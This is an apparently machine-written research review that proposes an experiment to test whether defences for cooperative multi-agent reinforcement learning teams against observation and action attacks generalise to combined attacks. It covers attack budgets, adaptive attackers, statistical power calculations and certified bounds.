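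*Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) covers the action channel. Its method, MARTA, trains a team for moments when one agent loses all control of its actuators and a fault policy takes over. An adversary with a limited budget chooses when this happens, which is meant to avoid the excessive caution that comes from training under constant attack. MARTA can be added to existing algorithms without changing their networks, and the paper suggests combining it with other robust methods. Pairing it with a state defence would be a simple way to train on both channels.

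In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) address IBAL's reliance on a single kind of attacker. They assume a team doesn't know its attacker's objective, and model a continuous range of possible objectives.

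## What test would show that a defence generalises?

Neither of the two combined-attack studies shows whether single-channel defences protect against combined attacks. In the predator-prey study, the defences had no measurable effect even on their own channels. In the StarCraft study, the only team trained on both channels was tested against a kind of attack it had already trained against. A better experiment would use defences that work on their own channels and test each team against an attacker trained to beat that team. The design below is a proposal based on the weaknesses of earlier tests, and its calculations are original analysis.

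### Check the defence on its own channel

The experiment should first test the state defence against state attacks and the action defence against action attacks, because a defence must work against the attack it was designed for before researchers can test whether its protection generalises. Each defence should prevent a substantial share of the undefended team's performance loss, say half, at the attack budget used in the main test. Researchers should set this threshold in advance, and retune or drop any defence that misses it.

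The defence also needs to have trained at that budget or a larger one, which M3DDPG probably had not in the predator-prey study.

The attack should reduce the undefended team's return by between a fifth and a half. That loss is large enough to show whether a defence reduces it, but short of the near-total defeats that may have hidden partial protection in StarCraft.

### Cross four teams with four attacks

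The core of the experiment is a grid of 16 combinations. Each one has a purpose:

| Team | No attack | State attack | Action attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Normal skill | Sets the state budget | Sets the action budget | Damage to prevent |
| State-defended | Cost of the defence | Does it work? | Transfer to the other channel | Transfer to both |
| Action-defended | Cost of the defence | Transfer to the other channel | Does it work? | Transfer to both |
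| Jointly defended | Cost of the defence | Cost of divided training | Cost of divided training | What training on both can achieve |

*Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* made a similar comparison for single simulated robots. Its jointly trained agents did better than standard agents and agents trained on one channel, whether the attack targeted observations, actions or both. The paper also reports that robustness to observation errors did not imply robustness to action errors, or vice versa. Its attacker has a separate strength setting for each channel, and setting one to zero turns the mixed attack into a single-channel attack. A team experiment should use the same kind of attacker, so that differences between columns don't come from unrelated attack methods.

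The jointly defended team provides a benchmark for the state defence. Suppose that under the combined attack the undefended team has a return of 60, the state-defended team 75 and the jointly defended team 90. The state defence then raises the return by 15, half of the 30 gained by training on both channels. Without the jointly defended team's return, nobody could tell whether the state defence fell short because it covers only one channel or because the attack is very hard to resist.

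All four teams should start from the same partly trained team and have the same amount of training, as in the StarCraft study. The jointly defended team should combine the same two defences that the other teams use separately. It will still face more disruption in training than the others, which could explain any advantage it has. A fifth team, trained only on action attacks but with a larger attack budget, would help to show whether the advantage comes from the extra disruption or from training on both channels. If it does as well as the jointly defended team, the severity of the training matters more than the number of channels.

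### Match the budgets by the damage they do

A budget of 0.02 on observations can't be compared directly with a budget of 0.05 on actions. The damage to the undefended team provides a common scale:

1. Attack the undefended team's observations with increasing budgets and record the loss at each one.
2. Do the same for its actions.
3. Choose a target loss, such as 20 points, and find the budget on each channel that causes it.
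4. Use these two budgets against every team.

Researchers have to match the attack budgets on the undefended team. If they adjusted the budgets until each defended team also lost 20 points, they would cancel out the protection they want to measure.

The curves from the first two steps also help check the attacker. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows. But in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacks on two or three agents were most effective at a budget of about 0.06, and larger budgets did not always do more damage. If damage falls as the budget grows, the attacker's search is missing harmful perturbations, and researchers should improve it before matching the budgets.

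The attack budget also includes how often attacks occur. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) disturbed a simulated robot's observations every 50 or every 100 steps, and disturbing them every 50 steps reduced its reward more.

The test needs two versions of the combined attack. One uses both budgets in full, to represent an attacker with access to both channels. The other scales both budgets down until the undefended team again loses 20 points. If a state defence prevents half of the loss from the state attack but almost none of the loss from this weaker combined attack, its failure can't be explained by combined attacks being more severe.

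The test should also vary how the attack is split between the state and action channels. For example, the attacker could use a share w of the state budget and 1 − w of the action budget, with w set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An even split might miss a team's weak point, since an attacker facing a state-defended team would probably do more damage by concentrating on actions. An attacker can also learn the split, as in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. If a fixed split does more damage than the learned one, the attacker has not learned the best balance.

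### Vary the number of victims

Defences are built on different assumptions about how many agents can be compromised at once, so the test should include attacks on one agent, on about half the team, and on the whole team.

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared AdapAM, their attack that alters one agent's observation at a time, with random perturbations of every agent's observation. Their results suggest that which attack does more harm depends on team size. On a StarCraft map with eight marines a side, an undefended team won no games under AdapAM and 6% under the random perturbations. With 27 marines against 30, the random perturbations did slightly more harm, with a win rate of 23% compared with 28% under AdapAM.

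Zhou and Liu (2023) point out in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker trained to perturb a fixed set of agents has to be retrained whenever that set changes. They instead search for an attack at every time step, starting with 400 random candidates, each specifying the victims and the actions they should take. The search repeatedly mixes candidates and keeps the ones that most reduce the team's estimated value. A second stage looks for false observations that make the victims choose those actions.

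This search needs a reliable estimate of team value. Testers often don't have access to the critic from training, and its estimates for bad actions may be inaccurate because it was trained on the assumption that every agent acts well. Zhou and Liu therefore train a new value network while the trained team plays with some random actions mixed in. The same approach could help in tests of QMIX teams, whose value estimates can also be unreliable for bad actions.

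### Use attackers that adapt and plan

After each team finishes training, the tester should freeze its policies and train a new attacker against them, giving every attacker the same computing time. An attacker trained against the undefended team may exploit weaknesses that the defended team no longer has and miss the ones it does have. *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* warns that agents can learn to get around a fixed attack mechanism, which gives a false sense of security.

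The attacker also has to plan over many steps, because the most harmful plan may help the team at first. In a chase, for example, the attacker might let one chaser get close to the prey while drawing the other two out of position. But planning attackers are harder to build, and Sun and colleagues note that training one may be impractical when the state is large.

Several methods help an attacker plan or search more widely. *c-MBA* (2022) learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to choose false observations, which reduced team rewards more than attacks without such a model. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* rewards the attacker for variety as well as damage, so that it doesn't settle on a single form of attack. Nobody can know beforehand which attacker will be strongest against a particular team, so the test should use several and score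 each team against the one that does the most damage. The tester should choose that attacker on one set of episodes and measure its damage on another, because an attacker that did well by chance in the first set would otherwise look stronger than it is.

AdapAM shows how an attacker can plan without seeing inside the team:

1. It watches the agents play and trains a copy of each one to imitate its behaviour.
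2. A separate policy learns by reinforcement learning which agent to attack at each step and which action that agent should take. Its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed.
3. AdapAM uses the copy's gradients to find a small change to the observation that makes the copy choose the target action.
4. It shows the altered observation to the real agent, which will often make the same mistake.

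The test should include black-box attackers like this partly because real attackers may not have the team's weights. Including them also helps reveal when a white-box attack is failing. An attacker with the weights could ignore them, so the best white-box attack should do at least as much damage as any black-box attack. If a white-box attack does less, the defence may have made the gradients unhelpful without making the team safer. On two StarCraft maps, undefended teams won 25% and 32% of their games under a white-box attack on one fixed agent, but none under AdapAM. Choosing the right victim and action seems to have mattered more than having the weights.

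Chen and colleagues also used AdapAM to attack teams trained with ROMANCE, the action defence. On the same two maps, the attack cut win rates from 91% and 94% to zero. The teams' average rewards under attack were only 0.10 and 0.23 points higher than the undefended teams', on a scale of about 20. This looks like strong evidence that an action defence doesn't protect against false observations.

But in the same study, ROMANCE seemed to have no measurable effect against attacks on its own channel at this severity. When an attacker directly controlled one agent's actions, ROMANCE teams won 19% and 22% of their games on these maps, compared with 17% and 25% for undefended teams. The defence therefore fails the first check in this design, and AdapAM's result can't show whether a working defence would have carried over. AdapAM also attacked at every step, while ROMANCE typically trains on a handful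 of altered actions per game. Chen and colleagues tested lower attack rates, down to 15% of steps, but only against undefended teams. Repeating those tests with ROMANCE would be more informative.

AdapAM changes only observations, so a test of combined state and action attacks would need to extend it. The extended attack could keep AdapAM's policy for picking a victim and a target action, and add a choice between misleading the victim through its observations and altering its action directly.

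### Measure more than the average return

The results should include both the return under attack and the percentage of return lost, since either figure alone can be misleading, as with the predator-prey scores.

Each team also needs testing with no attack and with weak attacks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that training for the worst case often makes agents too cautious under these milder conditions, which may be more common. Real attackers must get past protected sensors and may not find the strongest perturbation.

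Liu and colleagues' defence keeps several policies and shifts between them from one episode to the next, depending on the rewards it receives. Testing a defence like this takes a long series of episodes against the same attacker. Liu and colleagues bound how far its average return can fall short of that of the best policy in the set. With five policies, the bound drops to 5% of the largest possible return only after about 12,900 episodes. The defence may adapt much faster in practice, but results from the first few hundred episodes could be misleading.

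Return can also stay high despite serious damage. The MinMax attack in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes teams break their safety rules while still doing their task well. The table shows average results for a simulated hand controlled by six agents, three of them under attack. Each row is a training algorithm designed to keep the team within its safety limits.

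| Algorithm | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Safety cost, no attack | Safety cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.8 |

The safety cost rose for all four teams, and nearly doubled for MACPO. The reward showed no sign of a drop, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have concluded that the attack had failed. The small increases in reward may be due to chance, because the standard deviations under attack were between 37 and 67 points.

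Rewards can stay high under attack because riskier actions sometimes complete a task better. A second version of the MinMax attack steered three MACPO agents towards actions that the critic expected to earn a high reward. The reward rose to 567.2 and the safety cost to 122.5. Random noise raised MACPO's safety cost to 128.8, almost as much as the first version of MinMax did. Unlike that version, noise also cut the reward, to 497.4, which would have made the problem easier to notice.

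MinMax alters only observations, and these experiments don't include defences against observation attacks. They still show why every cell of the grid should include a measure of safety, such as collisions between chasers. A defence could protect the team's return from a combined attack without making collisions less likely.

### Train each defence many times

With a standard deviation of 70 points per episode, as in the predator-prey chase, small differences take a very large sample to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference δ between two teams at the usual 5% significance level, the number of episodes per team is

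n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 70² / δ²

Detecting a 2-point difference between two teams' averages takes about 19,200 episodes per team. Detecting a 2-point difference between their losses takes twice as many in each condition, about 38,400, because it involves four averages instead of two. The predator-prey study used 2,500, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference in losses of about 7.8 points. The undefended MADDPG team's total loss to the combined attack was smaller than that.

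Starting the attacked and unattacked episodes from the same positions would reduce the number of episodes needed. If returns from matching episodes have a correlation of 0.8, measuring a 2-point loss takes about 3,800 episodes instead of 19,200. The real correlation may be lower because the episodes diverge once the attack begins, so a pilot study should measure it.

More episodes can't make up for too few training runs, though, because luck in training also affects a team's score. If k is the number of training runs and n the number of episodes for each, the variance of a defence's average score is

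(variance between runs) / k + (variance between episodes) / (k · n)

Running more episodes per training run does not reduce the variation between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between defences would take about 98 training runs per defence, even with unlimited episodes. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 22 runs per defence with 500 episodes per run. This standard deviation is assumed, because the predator-prey study seems to have trained only one team per setting.

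Choosing a harsher attack and looking for a larger effect would be more practical than training a hundred teams. Comparing each team with its own unattacked score also helps, because this cancels some of the differences in skill between training runs.

Comparing win rates takes fewer games, but still more than most studies use. Telling a win rate of 45% from one of 55% takes about 390 games per team, while a test with 32 games can reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points. These figures again ignore variation between training runs.

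A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a defence failed to generalise. Researchers should decide in advance what benefit would be worth having, such as preventing 5 points of a 20-point loss. If the 95% interval for the benefit lies entirely below 5 points, the defence has failed by that standard. If the interval runs from −3 to 8, the experiment was too small to show whether the defence meets it.

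### What existing software can do

The benchmark by Gu and colleagues comes closest to supporting this experiment. It contains more than 60 tasks, including 12 in which several agents each control part of a robot's body. Separate modules alter what agents observe, the actions they send and the environment. Users can switch on several modules together, choose when they operate, and attack all agents or only some. Its code repository, SafeRL-Lab's *Robust Gymnasium*, lists both observation and action perturbations for all its multi-agent tasks, so a combined attack should be possible.

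Gu and colleagues did not run that test on teams. They trained two standard algorithms, MAPPO and independent PPO, to control a running robot divided between two agents, and disturbed observations, actions and rewards separately. Performance fell in each case, but less when they disturbed only part of the team. They applied the disturbances throughout training, so the results show how well agents learn under noise, not how a trained team copes with an attack. They did not include any defences designed for teams.

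The benchmark also lacks a ready-made attacker trained against the policy being tested. Its featured adversary is a large language model that receives the robot's state, its current and previous rewards and a permitted range of noise, and returns a false state. This attack harmed a simulated four-legged robot's performance more than uniform noise did. Researchers would have to connect their own learned attacker, which the software allows.

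The code released by Li and colleagues includes learned attackers for each channel but no combined attack, so researchers would have to write one. The code is modular, with defined interfaces for adding new algorithms.

Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle. The study by Li and colleagues took about 230,000 hours on consumer graphics cards, or 75 hours for each trained team and its 27 tests. At that rate, 22 training runs of each of the four kinds of team would take about 6,600 hours, roughly 3% of the original study's total. Adversarial training and new attackers would increase that time, perhaps several times over, but it would still be much less than the original study took.

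### What certified bounds could add

A test may miss the strongest attacker, no matter how many it includes. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a limit on the damage that any attack within the budget can do. Together, attacks and certificates give a range for a team's true worst case. If the strongest attack tested leaves the team with a return of 80 and a certificate guarantees at least 50, the worst-case return is between 50 and 80.

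For discrete actions, a certificate could show that no permitted false observation changes an agent's choice at a given step, which leaves only the action attack. For continuous actions, the certificate could give the full range of actions that false observations can cause, widened by the action budget. If every action in that range is safe, the combined attack can't cause an accident at that step.

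These guarantees get harder to obtain as teams grow. If the choices of ten agents are each certified independently at 95% of steps, all ten are certified together at only about 60% of steps. The certificates also need to cover the states that an action attack can push the team into and, for agents with memory, the effects of earlier false observations.

Existing bounds for whole episodes are too loose to be useful. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* limits the extra safety cost from attacking m agents' observations for K steps to

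2m² · ε · L · c · (p + γ/(1 − γ)) · (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the observation budget, L is the policies' sensitivity to errors, c limits one agent's effect on the safety cost, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in the next step. The bound is tightest when p is zero. Even then, with three victims among six agents, ε = 0.06, L = 1, c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, it passes 600 after six attacked steps. If each agent's cost is at most 1 per step, the team's total discounted cost can never exceed 600, so from then on the bound excludes no possible cost. It also doesn't cover altered actions.

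Step-by-step certificates are therefore more promising for now. Researchers could report the share of steps at which each team in the grid is certified, alongside its return under attack. A certificate applies only to the policies it was calculated for, so researchers would have to repeat the calculation for every training run.
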